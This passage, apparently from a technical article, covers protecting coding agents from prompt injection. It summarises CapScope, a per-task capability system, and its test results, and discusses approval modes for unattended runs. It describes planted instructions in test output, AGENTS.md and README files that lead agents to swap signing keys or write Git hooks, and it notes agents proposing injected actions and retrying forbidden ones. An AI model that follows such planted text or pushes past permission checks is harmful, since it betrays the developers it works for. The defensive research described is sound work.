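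The user also still has to approve the final commit, which may contain a long list of changes. Until then, nothing outside the session acts on the files. A staging tool could list changes to protected paths first, with a warning about what each will run. The list should include changes to the tool's own rules, since YoloFS, for example, keeps its path rules in a file in the project folder.

### Giving each task only the rights it needs

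A protected-path list has to name every dangerous file in advance. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes CapScope, a permission system built on an open-source coding agent called Pi. CapScope lists what the current task may use and refuses everything else. If a task needs changes only in `src`, the agent can't write to `.vscode`, even if nobody thought to protect that folder.

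CapScope decides what the task may use before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written:

1. A separate model call receives the user's request and the names of the project's files, but not their contents. It predicts which paths and commands the task will need.
2. Ordinary code checks the prediction and turns it into a fixed upper limit for the task.
3. When the main agent delegates work to a sub-agent, that sub-agent receives only the rights for its own part, within the limit.
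4. The harness checks every tool call against the rights of the agent that made it.

The researchers call each right a capability and define it as a pair (e, φ), where e is a type of action (read, write or execute) and φ is a test on the call's arguments, such as whether a path lies inside `src`. A capability covers a call if the action has type e and the arguments pass φ. Delegation can narrow a right but not widen it, because a sub-agent may receive (e, φ′) only if all arguments that pass φ′ also pass φ for some capability (e, φ) within the task's limit.

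The model can't change these rights because the harness stores them outside the conversation. Injected text may still cause an agent to propose a write, but the harness blocks the write unless that agent already has the right to make it.

Bouras and colleagues give the example of a developer who asks an agent to fix failing tests. One sub-agent runs the tests, and another edits the source. A planted message in the test output contains an instruction to replace a signing key in the source code. A single policy for the whole task has to allow source edits so that the bug can be fixed, so it would also allow an edit that replaces the key. Under CapScope, the sub-agent that reads the message can run tests but can't write any files.

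The researchers used five small Python projects, each with one bug, and hid the same kind of malicious instruction in one of five places. They ran each combination three times under each of four sets of rules, for a total of 300 runs, all with the model qwen3.5-flash.

| Rules | Injected action carried out | Bug fixed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
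| A fixed list of forbidden paths and commands | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One policy written for the task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

Under CapScope, the model still proposed the injected action in 34 runs, so nearly all of the improvement over the shared policy came from the harness refusing those actions. The fixed list barely helped because the attacks used ordinary project files and scripts, which a list of dangerous paths doesn't protect. The test didn't include writes to files such as `tasks.json` or Git hooks, so it didn't measure how well protected-path lists work for those files.

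All three successful attacks on CapScope came from `AGENTS.md`, which the agent loads automatically. Under the shared task policy, attacks from that file also succeeded most often, in 11 of 15 runs, compared with seven successes each for the README and skill files. These results strengthen the case for protecting instruction files from an agent's edits, at least when later sessions have broad rights.

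CapScope completed as many repairs as the shared policy but took much longer. Some of the extra time came from agents that repeatedly tried a forbidden action, and five runs reached the 15-minute limit. Of the seven runs counted as failures, two failed because the first step had left out permission to edit the source. In two others, the sub-agent without write access found the correct fix, but the fix never reached the sub-agent that could make it. The remaining three had fixed the bug but ran out of time.

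Predicting the necessary files is probably harder in a large project, and a limit that is too wide lets some attacks through. The researchers didn't test malicious file names, although file names are included in the first model call. CapScope can't restrict what an allowed command does. For example, running the tests executes the project's own code, which could write a Git hook, so the test command still needs a sandbox.

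### Runs with no user present

Nobody is there to answer a prompt during a nightly job or a long cloud task, so the harness has to refuse an action that needs approval, pass it to a reviewer, or let it run. If it lets every such action run, the protected-path list has no effect in the sessions people watch least.

Claude Code offers both of the safer choices. Scripted runs refuse protected writes by default, and a developer can start a run in auto mode to send those writes to the classifier instead. Before version 2.1.302, some scripted runs could start in auto mode without the developer choosing it, for instance if the developer had turned off telemetry. Specifying the mode in the script is therefore safer than relying on the default.

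A scripted run usually has no user to ask after repeated blocks in auto mode, so Claude Code refuses the action and continues. The run may finish with part of the work missing, and a script that checks only whether the program finished might not detect this. Anyone who reads the results should also look for refused actions.

Sometimes the harness can't tell whether the user is there. For deletions of important folders in auto and bypass modes, Claude Code shows a terminal prompt with a two-minute countdown and refuses the deletion if nobody answers. After three unanswered prompts, it refuses further deletions of this kind immediately. The same design would suit protected paths, since it would let a user who is present answer without holding up the task for hours when nobody is there.

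For its own staff, OpenAI combines Codex's automatic reviewer with the mandatory sandbox. VS Code's Autopilot and worktree sessions skip approval. If the user has turned on a sandbox, it still limits terminal commands in these sessions, but it does not limit the agent's edit tool.

Many people run unattended agents in containers and turn off all prompts. This limits the damage only if the container is separate from the developer's files. If it shares the project folder with the host machine, a hook that the agent writes to `.git` remains after the container stops and runs when the developer next commits on the host. It is safer to let the agent work on its own clone and push the result to a branch. The push leaves out hooks in `.git` but includes tracked files such as `.vscode/tasks.json`, which need review.

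### When the user wants the configuration changed

People also ask agents to change configuration, such as by adding a debug setup, connecting an MCP server or installing a commit hook. A harness that refused every write to a protected path would block this work, and some users would turn the protection off. Zhong and colleagues found cases where users turned off sandboxes that blocked legitimate work, such as running tests.

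Claude Code avoids a complete ban by restricting shell commands more than its edit tool. With the sandbox on, a shell command can't write to `.vscode`, but the agent can still propose the same change through the edit tool, and the user or the classifier decides whether to allow it. The edit tool also shows a diff, which a shell command may not. However, programs that generate configuration will fail in the sandbox, so the agent has to write the files itself or the user has to run the generator.

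If the user allows edits to `.claude` for a whole session, it makes sense to do those edits in a separate session that contains no web pages or bug reports, and then close it. If the permission stayed active during the next task, injected text could lead the agent to edit `.claude` without another approval.

CapScope can take the permission from the user's request. If the user asks for a new entry in `tasks.json`, the first model call can include the right to write that file, with no further prompt. An injection could still add a different task, because the user has authorised writing to the file but not the specific contents. If the agent later needs a path outside the limit, the harness can ask the user to approve that one right. Bouras and colleagues turned this option off in their tests, so they have no data on how often users would have to respond.

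An unattended agent can do the same work without special permission by saving the proposed configuration under an ordinary name, such as `proposed-tasks.json`. The user later reads the file and moves it into place, which takes a minute. The editor doesn't act on the file until the user moves it.
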